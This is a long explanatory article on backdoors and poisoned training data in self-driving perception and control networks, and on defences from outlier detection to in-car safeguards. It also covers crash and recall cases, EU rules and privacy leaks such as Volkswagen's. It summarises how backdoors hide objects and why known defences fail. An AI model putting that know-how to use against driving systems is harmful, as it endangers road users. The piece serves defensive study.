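Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested similar attacks on the sign recognition in four popular consumer car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They used altered stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, and designed the alterations on publicly available networks because the carmakers keep theirs secret.

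Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three attempts. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

The researchers think that a form of memory explains much of the difference. After three of the four cars had seen a sign for one second, they kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they passed the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once. If the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and the attack works at each with probability p, the chances of overall success are

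hiding: p¹⁰  appearing: 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

At p = 0.5, hiding succeeds about 0.1% of the time and appearing about 99.9%.

Memory cannot explain the whole pattern, however. The only car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The attacks may have transferred badly from public networks to the carmakers' own. The tests also took place at 5 mph in a rooftop car park, which gave each car many more chances to detect the sign than it would have on a street. The team judged success by what the car displayed to the driver and did not measure braking.

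### What carries over to poisoning

Both studies cover attacks on trained models, but a tracker or a brake responds to a detector's error in the same way whatever caused it. A backdoor that hides an object must therefore also hide it for many frames in a row to cause a collision, and the backdoor's attack success rate is not a crash rate either.

The low success rates on commercial cars apply less well to backdoors. A backdoor is part of the car's own network, so the attack does not have to transfer from one network to another. It can also work more consistently than a sticker. In Zhang and colleagues' lidar test, the network missed the parked saloon in 96% of scans. If the remaining 4% were spread at random, the chance that four given consecutive scans all detected the saloon would be 0.04⁴, or less than three in a million. A tracker that needs four detections in a row would almost never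 register the car. The true chance is probably higher, because successful scans cluster too. Zhang and colleagues did not run a tracker.

A tracker cannot correct errors caused by a backdoor in a later module. The attack on trajectory prediction worked on recorded paths, so the module predicted a false future path for a car the system had already detected. The controller that Burbano and colleagues backdoored runs after planning, and it responded to a correct measurement of the distance to the car ahead with dangerous acceleration and braking. An end-to-end network may have no separate tracker.

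### A second sensor

A car with cameras and lidar may detect with one sensor what it misses with the other. This helps most when a separate network processes each sensor's data and the car brakes if either network detects an obstacle. But the car then also brakes when either network detects an obstacle that isn't there.

Many newer systems feed camera and lidar data into a single network. In *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025) attacked finished networks of this kind in a simulator and found that combining the sensors gave limited protection. They show a simulated collision in which the network failed to detect the car ahead. Their work builds on an earlier attack that used a 3D-printed object shaped to evade cameras and lidar at once.

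If the camera and lidar networks learn from separately labelled data, a poisoning attacker has to corrupt both datasets. A joint network usually learns from one set of bounding boxes, so deleting a single box trains it to ignore that object in both the camera image and the lidar scan.

### Emergency braking and the human supervisor

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what the car's software recorded second by second.

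The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. At 71 km/h, a car with the latency and braking of the worked example needs about 38 metres to stop, so the detection came early enough. The software failed to classify her consistently and to predict her path. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before settling on a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, although she was walking across the road.

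The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside marked crossings, although the company's operators told investigators they routinely encountered such people. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB traced the error to this gap in the design, so the crash is not an example of poisoning.

The software placed the woman squarely in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. She was then about 22 metres away, and the car needed about 27 metres to stop once braking began. Braking at once would still have reduced the impact speed, but Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before responding to an emergency because it was worried about violent braking after false alarms. After that second, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, as it did whenever it could no longer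 avoid a collision within its braking limits. The car hit her at 63 km/h.

One of those limits was on how quickly braking could build up. The system let deceleration increase by at most 5 m/s² per second, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking at 7 m/s². With the same limit, the car in the worked example would need 29.9 metres to stop, and missing even one frame would leave it too little room.

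Two further safeguards could have prevented the death. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies thought that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. These results are a best case, since the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

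The other safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier.

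A supervisor can do much less when the danger appears suddenly. If the brakes in the worked example take effect 1.5 seconds after the pedestrian appears, because the driver needs that long to respond, the car hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h, as it does after ten missed frames. A driver who first waits to see whether the car will brake by itself loses more time.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to expect pedestrians anywhere on the road. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. A separate emergency system would also help in a backdoored car, if it was not trained on the same corrupted data.

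### One fault in every car

A software fault can affect a whole fleet at once, unlike a human driver's bad habit. In a recall notice to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American robotaxi company Waymo reported that all 3,067 of its vehicles capable of driverless operation had a fault that could make them drive past a stopped school bus while its lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

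The fault came from the interaction between two modules. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September 2025 and recorded the first known incident on 22 September. It decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it in every car between 5 and 17 November. Police issued 12 citations, and nobody was hurt. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record, an online case registry.

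Other recalls followed in 2026. In May NHTSA acknowledged one for 3,791 driving systems that might take a car into standing water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter motorway roadworks at speed because the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or prioritised avoiding other hazards. On 18 May alone, seven of these cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo had updated every driverless car by 29 June, but in November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed motorway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). California had barred the cars from its motorways only days before, according to Sinkewicz's *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026).

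A backdoor would spread through a fleet in the same way, and a trigger beside a busy road could affect every car that passed it. The backdoor would probably take longer to repair than the school-bus fault. Waymo's engineers could find that fault by studying a rising number of incidents, but a rare trigger might cause only one. A manufacturer could still restrict where its cars drive while it looks for the cause, as Waymo did twice in the spring of 2026.

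### Crashes and poisoned data

The NTSB did not attribute any part of the Tempe crash to poisoned training data, and Waymo did not attribute anything to it in its two recall reports. Researchers staged or simulated the crashes that were caused by poisoning, such as those in the tests by Han and colleagues and by Burbano and colleagues.

A collision caused by a backdoor could be hard to recognise. The records that investigators used in Tempe show what the software detected and when. Similar records from a backdoored car might show that the network missed a pedestrian in 20 consecutive frames, but an ordinary gap in the training data could produce the same result. To tell the two causes apart, investigators would need the training data or the network itself, and some idea of what the trigger was.

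Recall notices give much less detail than crash investigations. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of a defect, which Waymo left empty in both reports, although it described the faults elsewhere on the form. Nothing in the reports suggests tampering, but a description as short as "failing to recognize the construction zone" does not explain why the network failed, so a recall notice could describe the effects of poisoning without anyone noticing.

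## Finding corrupted data and limiting its effect

### Records of origin and access

An investigator who suspects poisoning needs to know whether anyone changed the recordings before training. Cryptography can reveal such changes. When the car saves a clip, its computer calculates a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. The storage server checks the signature when the clip arrives, and the training program checks it again before using the clip.

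This assumes that nobody has stolen the key and that the clip was genuine when the car signed it. If a manufacturer trains only on its own cars' recordings, the attack on world models requires editing stored video, which signatures would expose. They would not expose a staged street scene or a tampered data logger that changes the readings before the car signs them. Labels need separate signatures, which prove who wrote a label but not that it is right. Checking a downloaded dataset against the publisher's hash reveals whether someone swapped a file on the hosting site, but not whether the publisher altered it before release. These limits follow from how signatures and hashes work, not from tests on driving models.

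Access controls reduce the number of people who can change the data. A manufacturer can let annotators add labels without letting them overwrite video, require a second person to approve bulk edits, and keep a log that nobody can rewrite. Dividing the work among several labelling firms offers limited protection, because one firm could still handle enough images to plant a backdoor. Han and colleagues needed only 20 altered images for their lane-detection backdoor, and a firm that handled 5% of their dataset would have 181. Dividing the work is more useful if two firms label the same frames and someone compares the results.

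### Checking labels and recorded paths

A second network or sensor can do the same job with fewer resources. If a lidar scan contains a car-sized cluster of points where the annotator drew no box, a reviewer looks at the frame. This check suits the lidar attack described earlier, which depends on missing boxes. The check relies on the second network not having been trained on the same poisoned data. It cannot detect altered images whose labels look right, or corruption in unlabelled video. It also takes a lot of labour. If two unpoisoned networks disagree on 2% of a million frames, reviewers must check 20,000 frames.

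Liao and colleagues used a vision-language model to screen the poisoned images from their own lane-detection attack, and it flagged only 3% to 6% of them. At their lowest poisoning rate, 177 of roughly 17,700 images were altered, so the model would flag about nine. That could be enough to start an investigation, but if the model also flagged 1% of the clean images, those nine would be mixed in with about 175 false alarms.

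Recorded paths are easier to check because they are short lists of positions on a known map. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) covers several defences for this kind of data, including counting how often vehicles leave the road. When the attacker's false path was a curve, the share of off-road events rose from 5% to 9% with 10% of the data poisoned, and to about 17% with 30% poisoned. When the false path showed sudden braking, the share stayed below 5%, because a braking car stays on the road.

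Another defence groups similar paths together and has a person inspect a few from each group. If a share r of a group is false, the chance that n randomly chosen paths include no false one is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If half the paths in a group are false, inspecting seven reduces the chance of missing every false path to below 1%. With 5% of the data poisoned, inspecting fewer than 200 of 9,041 paths gave a 99% chance of finding at least one false path. Grouping may have contributed little to this result, though, because inspecting 90 paths drawn at random from the whole set would also give a 99% chance (0.95⁹⁰ is just under 1%). Grouping could help more at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, where random inspection would require about 4,600 paths.

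Both methods depend on the inspector recognising a false path on sight, which is doubtful for attacks that use physically possible movements. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues found existing defences "not very effective" against their attack of this kind.

### Looking for outliers inside the network

Poisoned examples that look ordinary to a person may still stand out inside the trained network. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed a way to find them from the network's activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute for each input. It works as follows:

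1. Train the network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the activations R(xᵢ) of a late layer for each.
3. Subtract the average activation, R̄, and find the direction v in which the results vary most.
4. Give each example an outlier score, τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the developer thinks possible.
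6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The method works because the network relies on the trigger to produce the attacker's answer, which pushes the activations of poisoned examples away from those of clean ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with one label, Δ the distance between the average clean and average poisoned activation, and σ² the largest variance of either group in any direction. The distance between the groups adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ² along the line that joins them. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups almost completely if

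Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

At ε = 5%, the guarantee requires a distance of about 11σ, which adds a variance of 5.7σ² and makes that line stand out. At ε = 1%, it requires about 24σ, so light poisoning is harder to find, although the method can also work at shorter distances than the guarantee requires.

The team tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. With 250 poisoned images, the network misclassified about 90% of test images that contained the trigger. Removing the outliers and retraining brought the error rate on those images to within one percentage point of a clean network's.

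Removing unusual examples also discards good data. A developer who allows for 250 poisoned images removes 375 from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in all, and at least 3,500 of those are clean. In road data, the unusual examples would probably include half-hidden children and overturned lorries, so removing them could create the sort of gap that accidental labelling errors leave.

An attacker can also make poisoned images hard to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that carry correct labels and do not visibly contain the trigger. In a set of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, the spectral signatures method was meant to flag 135. For most image pairs tested, none of the flagged images was poisoned, even though the researchers had told the algorithm which category to search.

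Activation clustering, a related method, splits the activations for each label into two groups and treats an unusually small group as suspect. It assumes that poisoned examples form their own group, but clean examples, such as pedestrians filmed at night, might also form one. Both methods need the recordings in one place, so federated learning, in which recordings stay in the cars, requires different defences.

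### Augmentation and masking

Developers often enlarge a dataset with modified or artificial versions of its examples, a practice called data augmentation. Some researchers have suggested that this dilutes poisoning, because programs that generate examples tend to reproduce the most common features of the old ones. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks* (Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on three-dimensional point clouds and found the opposite.

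They trained a neural network classifier to tell two kinds of object apart, using 1,500 files of each. To poison one of the classes, they deleted a random half of the points from some of its files and left the labels unchanged. In half of the experiments, they trained the classifier directly on these files. In the others, they used the files to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces artificial examples, and then trained the classifier on the GAN's output. Every test used the same 600 unaltered files, and the results are averages over five runs.

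| Poisoning rate | Attack success without the GAN | Attack success with the GAN |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

The percentages understate the damage because Lazrag and colleagues divide the number of newly missed objects by all 600 test files, although only 300 belong to the poisoned class. As a share of those 300, the network newly missed about 35% with the GAN and 12% without it at the 40% rate.

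It is uncertain whether the same would happen with road data. The objects came from ModelNet, a collection of computer-aided design models, and a real lidar scan of a street is much sparser and more cluttered. The team also replaced the real shapes in the poisoned class with artificial ones and kept the other class real, whereas a developer would often mix real and artificial shapes. The attack had no trigger, so the experiment does not show that augmentation strengthens a backdoor, although the team considers this possible.

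Lazrag and colleagues also estimated the effect on a car's decisions, at 4% without the GAN and 13% with it. They calculated both figures by entering the attack success rates into a model of how faults spread between a car's functions, rather than by measuring how often a car made wrong decisions. They set some of the model's weights by hand, and each estimate is roughly three-quarters of the corresponding attack success rate.

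Masking, or hiding part of the data during training, gave better results in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*. The training program hid each surrounding vehicle with a probability of 75%, so the network often learned from scenes in which the triggering car was missing. Accuracy on clean data fell only slightly. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, the network's predictions for triggered scenes were on average 7.5 metres from the attacker's false path, only about a metre closer than those of a clean network. At 30%, masking moved the predictions only 80 centimetres further from the false path. Masking is therefore most useful against an attacker who can alter only a small share of the recordings.

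### Why defences for image classifiers transfer poorly

Most defences against backdoors come from image classification, where the network picks one answer from a fixed list. Trigger reconstruction is a good example. For each class c, the defender searches for a pattern t and a mask m, which sets where the pattern goes, that minimise

average of ℓ(f((1 − m)x + mt), c) + λ|m|

The first term is small if the pattern makes the network assign any image x to class c. The second term penalises large patterns, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The defender runs a separate search for each class. A network without a backdoor usually requires a large pattern for every class. If a tiny pattern is enough for "speed limit 80", the network may have a backdoor that produces that answer.

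A lane detector outputs the coordinates of points along each lane rather than a class from a fixed list. An attacker could train it to shift those points by any distance or rotate them by any angle, so the defender does not know which wrong output to search for. Han and colleagues ruled out two well-known defences for this reason. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers, needs a target class, and STRIP checks whether the predicted class stays the same when the defender overlays another image. Trajectory prediction poses the same problem. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are also hard to apply, because they start by grouping examples by class label and these tasks have none. A developer could treat the whole dataset as one group, but the direction of greatest variation might then separate day from night instead of corrupted examples from clean ones.

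Object detectors assign classes, but they make many predictions for each image. One common design considers about 17,100 candidate boxes (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*). A backdoor may also make an object disappear, which leaves no wrong class to examine. Some researchers have adapted trigger reconstruction to detectors, but their methods assume that the attacker targets one class of object. Several known attacks work on any class (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*).

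### Repairing a trained network

A developer can try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. Pruning deletes neurons (the network's small computing units) that are rarely active on clean images, on the theory that only the trigger activates them. Fine-tuning trains the network further on clean data, which is meant to erase the backdoor. Both methods need images that the developer knows are clean.

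Neither pruning nor fine-tuning has worked well on lane detection. Han and colleagues found that pruning followed by fine-tuning did not remove their backdoor. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024), 50 rounds of fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate by about seven percentage points, and pruning damaged normal accuracy before it removed the backdoor. Liao and colleagues reduced their attack's success rate from 74% to 64% by fine-tuning, while heavy pruning ruined the network's normal accuracy.

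*Detector Collapse* (2024) reported similar results for object detection, using a collection of everyday photographs. After fine-tuning, the detector's accuracy score on triggered images was still below 13%. Pruning did not restore accuracy either, probably because the same neurons served both the backdoor and normal detection.

Dunnett and colleagues had more success with a method designed for detectors. They compute a small change to one object in a clean image that makes the detector misclassify or miss the object. Because a backdoor is a built-in weakness, this change tends to exploit it even though the defender has never seen the trigger. They then train the detector to recognise the altered object correctly, with an extra loss that applies only to the predictions for that object. Without this extra loss, the thousands of predictions for the rest of the image would dilute the correction.

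In tests on traffic signs with 100 clean images, the method reduced the median attack success rate to 3.7%, compared with 65% for the best older method. The detector correctly recognised 86% of the triggered signs, up from 43%. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by as much as a tenth, which a manufacturer might not accept in a car.

The 3.7% combines two kinds of attack. The repair cut the success rate to 1.4% for attacks that made the detector misread a sign, but the rate was still 25% for those that made it miss the sign entirely. Missing a stop sign is among the most dangerous errors a driving system can make, so the 25% matters more. The repair also does not address backdoors that make the detector see objects that are not there.

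Dunnett and colleagues also report that data poisoning alone is much worse at hiding objects from camera-based detectors than its inventors had claimed. To hide objects reliably in their tests, they also had to change the training loss, which the supplier of a pretrained model could do but a labelling firm could not.

### Safeguards in the vehicle

Software in the car can also look for triggers while the car is driving. TRACE, a method by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, blends different backgrounds into a camera image and measures how much the detector's confidence in each object changes. A real car is easier to recognise on a road than in the sky, but a trigger produces nearly the same confidence against any background. Stop signs do too, because they all look alike, so TRACE compares suspicious objects with reference pictures to avoid false alarms. A separate test adds extra objects to the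 image to find triggers that make the detector miss objects.

TRACE detected triggered images about 30% better than earlier methods on a standard measure. *BadDet* (2022) introduced one of those earlier methods, Detector Cleanse, which requires the defender to know details of the attack. TRACE does not require this, but it must run the network many times for each image. One demonstration used 50 backgrounds, which at ten frames a second would mean 500 runs of the network per second for every camera. The method is therefore better suited to checking stored clips than live images during driving.

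A car can instead limit the damage without identifying the trigger, using either a second sensor with a separately trained model or a rule written by an engineer. Poisoned training data cannot change such a rule, which could be to brake whenever lidar measures something solid within the stopping distance (20.7 metres at 50 km/h in the earlier example). However, spray or a drifting plastic bag could also make the car brake, and a car with only cameras usually needs a neural network to estimate distances before it can apply the rule.

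Limits on the car's movements give weaker protection. Suppose that a rule caps sideways acceleration at 3 m/s². This would soften the sharp left turn that Chen and colleagues triggered in their simulator, but the car could still move 3.5 metres sideways, about the width of a lane, in

t = √(2 × 3.5 / 3) ≈ 1.5 seconds

A rule against leaving the lane would be stricter, but it will enforce the wrong lane if it takes the lane's position from a backdoored network. The attack tests described earlier did not measure how many collisions such rules would prevent. The closest evidence is Volvo's simulation of how its own emergency braking would have performed in the Tempe crash, but that crash did not involve poisoning.

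If a manufacturer discovers a backdoor after release, it can restore an earlier version of the cars' software, but this works only if that version doesn't contain the backdoor. Altered clips that remained in the data store for a year may have affected several releases, so the manufacturer needs a record of which clips were used in each version to know how far back to go. Restoring an older version also brings back any faults that later updates had fixed.

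### Vehicle cybersecurity and update rules

European law requires some of these precautions for vehicles, but only in general terms. Under UN Regulation 155, a manufacturer must have an audited cybersecurity management system before it can get approval for a new type of vehicle. The system must cover suppliers and the vehicle's development, production and use. The EU has applied the regulation to new types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Mrázik, a lawyer at Kinstellar, notes that the EU's NIS 2 directive on network security also applies.

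The regulation's list of threats includes staff who abuse their access to a manufacturer's servers, which would cover an employee who alters stored clips, but it does not name poisoned training data. How closely an approval authority examines the stored training data therefore depends largely on whether the manufacturer identifies it as a risk.

UN Regulation 156 sets similar requirements for software updates. The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering, record which software each vehicle type uses, and check whether a change requires new approval. If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. A backdoored update would install normally, so this requirement would not apply.

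ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from 2024, deals more directly with training data. It sets out how to manage the safety of AI in road vehicles, including how to specify, collect, check and maintain datasets. It mainly addresses errors and gaps in the data, though careful dataset checks could also reveal some poisoning. Carmakers handle sabotage under a separate cybersecurity standard.

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle, and the manufacturer must report safety problems once the vehicle is in use. These checks focus on how the vehicle behaves, so they can miss backdoors, as the RDW's road tests can. Supervised systems fall under other rules, mainly UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance.

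### The AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The European Commission's *Article 15* summary lists data and model poisoning among the attacks that providers should prevent. The article's text, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, calls for measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of training data or pretrained components.

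However, Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved cars. Article 2(2) exempts products under the vehicle approval laws from most of the Act's high-risk duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, rewrote Article 2(2) but kept this exemption. For high-risk AI in these products, only the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on real-world testing, and the closing Articles 102 to 112 apply. Provisions on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test schemes, will apply only once the vehicle laws incorporate the Act's high-risk requirements.

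The Act applies to cars indirectly, through future vehicle legislation. According to the European Commission's *Article 107* page, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain new rules under the main type-approval regulation. The *Article 109* page describes the same duty for rules under the vehicle safety regulation. Both duties cover AI that serves as a safety component, and the requirements include Article 15. Because the Commission only has to take the requirements into account, it still has some freedom over what it writes about poisoning.

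The amending regulation also sets no deadline for adding matching requirements to vehicle laws. According to its introduction, this is expected "in due course". For machinery, which the same regulation moved into the exempt group, the Commission must adopt equivalent safety requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. Until the vehicle rules exist, a carmaker's duty to guard its training data against poisoning comes mainly from Regulation 155's general risk assessment and, where the recordings show identifiable people, from the GDPR's security duty.

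## What sensor recordings reveal and how central stores leak

Leaked driving data can harm people even if nobody alters it. The recordings show where people live, whom they travel with and when they are away from home. A manufacturer may keep them for hundreds of thousands of cars in one place. How much a leak reveals depends first on which sensor made the recording.

### Cameras, microphones and lidar

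Exterior cameras film anyone on the street. *Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2022) points out that ordinary detection software can find faces, number plates and written text in the footage. Shopfronts and street signs are often enough to locate a clip that has no coordinates. A recording of a woman unlocking her front door therefore links her face to an address, and also to a number plate if there is a car in the drive.

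One clip covers a few seconds of someone's life, but a fleet passes the same houses repeatedly, so anyone who could search a large store of recordings for one number plate might get a list of times and places for a person who has never owned one of the company's cars. Xie and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of risk. Recordings from a whole city can also show the layout of sensitive sites, and a fleet of connected cameras could serve as a surveillance network.

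Cabin cameras and microphones record fewer people in more detail. They can pick up who sits next to the driver, what the two talk about and whom they mention. Some systems also produce health data, because they track the driver's eyes to detect drowsiness or measure heart rate to detect an emergency. A car can warn a drowsy driver without storing a recording, though, if it measures how long the eyes stay closed and then deletes the images.

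Lidar shows shapes without colour or readable print, so a scan reveals less than a photograph. Detail falls quickly with distance. If a sensor's laser pulses are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° vertically, neighbouring points at 20 metres are about 7 cm apart horizontally and 14 cm vertically. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide returns roughly 87 points. At 60 metres the same person returns about ten. A sequence of close scans can capture build and gait, but ten points show little more than the presence of something upright. The buildings in the scan are much easier to recognise, and matching them to a three-dimensional map of the city can show where the car was.

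### Driving signals

A car also records speed, steering angle, pedal positions and hundreds of other readings from its own components. Outsiders know little about which of these a manufacturer keeps. *I Know Where You Parked Last Summer* (2020) describes a tool that taps into a car's internal networks to find out what data the car collects, because no official source gives this information. PPC Land's *VW software subsidiary exposes data of 800,000 electric vehicles* reports that the German motoring club ADAC found that a Mercedes B-Class transmitted its location every two minutes, along with fuel level, tyre pressure and activations of the safety systems.

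Seemingly harmless pedal and steering data can identify a driver, because people drive in recognisably different ways. For *Automobile Driver Fingerprinting* (2016), Enev, Takakuwa and colleagues recorded data from the internal network of one saloon car while 15 people took turns driving it. Each person did a set of manoeuvres in a car park and then drove a loop of about 80 km through the Seattle area. The team trained classifiers on 90% of each person's data and tested them on the rest. Using all the sensors, the classifiers identified the right driver every time, compared with a one in 15 chance from guessing. Accuracy stayed high with less than eight minutes of training data per driver. With more data, a single sensor such as the brake pedal was nearly enough to identify the driver.

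Because everyone drove the same car on the same route, the classifiers could not tell drivers apart by vehicle or road. But they only had to choose among 15 people whose driving they had been trained on. Picking one driver out of a whole fleet is much harder. If a classifier wrongly matched one driver in a thousand, it would produce about 1,000 false matches in a fleet of a million. A more realistic use is to work out which member of a household was driving, which could turn a record of a car's journeys into a record of one person's journeys.

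### Why a location trace identifies someone without a name

Location is probably the most revealing of these data types. Xie and colleagues mention trips to psychiatrists, hospitals and places of worship, from which someone could infer a person's health or religion. *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (Yuca, Matyunin and colleagues, 2025) also treats location as one of the main privacy concerns for connected cars.

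Companies often replace the owner's name with a random code, which privacy lawyers call pseudonymisation. Here is an invented trace of a car that appears in the data only as "7F3A":

| Parked from | Parked until | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 18:40 | Tuesday 07:25 | Outside 14 Mill Lane |
| Tuesday 07:58 | Tuesday 16:31 | Staff car park of a school |
| Tuesday 16:50 | Tuesday 17:45 | Addiction clinic |
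| Tuesday 18:10 | Wednesday 07:24 | Outside 14 Mill Lane |
| Wednesday 07:59 | Wednesday 16:30 | Staff car park of a school |

The overnight stop is almost certainly the driver's home, and the long weekday stop is a workplace. The school's website lists its teachers, and a doorbell or an old phone book gives the surname at number 14. Only one person is likely to match both. Because the same code links every row, the clinic visit can be traced to that person too.

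A rough calculation shows why the pair of places is so much more revealing than either one alone. Suppose that N people work in a region, h of them live in the same few streets as the driver, and w of them work at the same site. If home and workplace were unrelated, the expected number of people who share both would be

h × w / N

If 500,000 people work in the region, 200 of them live in the surrounding streets and 60 work at the school, the expected number of other people who match both places is 0.024, so a second match is unlikely. If someone knows each place only to within a district of 20,000 workers, the expected number rises to 800. Real numbers are somewhat higher because people tend to work near home.

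Golle and Partridge measured the effect for the American workforce in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs* (2009). They counted how many workers share the same home area and the same work area. The median was one, the worker alone, for census blocks (often a single city block), 21 for the larger census tracts, and 34,980 for counties. Deleting the name from a precise trace therefore does little to protect the typical commuter's anonymity unless the locations are also made much less precise.

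### The Volkswagen leak

The Volkswagen Group's data leak of late 2024 left records from about 800,000 electric cars open to outsiders for months. The group's software subsidiary, Cariad, had collected the data from VW, Seat, Audi and Skoda cars and stored them in Amazon's cloud. The records were telematics data, which a connected car transmits about its position and condition, and did not include video for training driving software. *Data leak affecting owners of Volkswagen Group electric vehicles* (Złotowski, 2025) lists location, battery level and the times when drivers switched their cars on and off.

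An anonymous whistleblower discovered the problem, and the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, investigated it with the news magazine Der Spiegel. According to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*, a misconfiguration had let outsiders access a recent memory dump from a Cariad application. A memory dump is a copy of everything in a program's working memory at one moment, which developers use to find faults. A program has to hold its access keys in memory while it reads files in the cloud, so the dump contained them. Linus Neumann of the CCC compared this to "a huge bunch of keys" under too small a doormat. Anyone with the access keys could open the storage just as the application could.

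The slides for Flüpke and Kreil's *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* show a search that began with the company's public web addresses and ended at the memory dump. The investigators did not need to break into a car or steal an employee's password. Strong encryption of the storage would not have helped much, as long as the application's keys could unlock it.

The CCC alerted Cariad on 26 November 2024. Electrek's *Massive data leak at Volkswagen exposes 800,000 EV drivers* (2024) reported that the CCC also informed Germany's interior ministry and the state police, and allowed 30 days for repairs before making the leak public. Cariad responded within hours and closed the gap. Der Spiegel published the story on 27 December.

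For about 460,000 of the cars, the location data were precise enough to reveal a driver's daily life. Outsiders could also link these data to owners' names, email addresses and in some cases mobile numbers, according to it-daily's *VW Leaked EV Users’ Daily Routes*. About 300,000 of the 800,000 cars were in Germany. Techzine reported that the data covered more than 30 electric cars belonging to the Hamburg police, and Electrek lists entrepreneurs and suspected intelligence staff among the owners. A foreign intelligence service could have searched the data for cars that regularly parked outside a German agency or an American base, and a blackmailer could have searched for cars parked outside brothels, prisons and addiction clinics.

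Der Spiegel tested the data on two politicians. *Oops* (Lilli, 2024) recounts that the data placed one at his father's retirement home and at a military barracks, and the other at her physiotherapist's. The second was Nadja Weippert, a mayor and member of the state parliament in Lower Saxony. Her VW ID.3 had recorded its position every time she switched it off, according to TechRadar's *Over 800,000 electric car owners and drivers may have had private info*. This produces a list of parking places much like the invented one above.

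### What the company said

Volkswagen disputed that the data were easy to exploit. In a statement quoted in CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024), it said the CCC had accessed pseudonymised data in a "very complex, multi-stage process" and had identified individual customers only by bypassing several security mechanisms and combining different datasets. It added that passwords and payment details were not affected, that the CCC never had access to the cars, and that nobody else had opened the data. Cariad said it collected the data to improve batteries and their software and had never combined the data in a way that would identify people.

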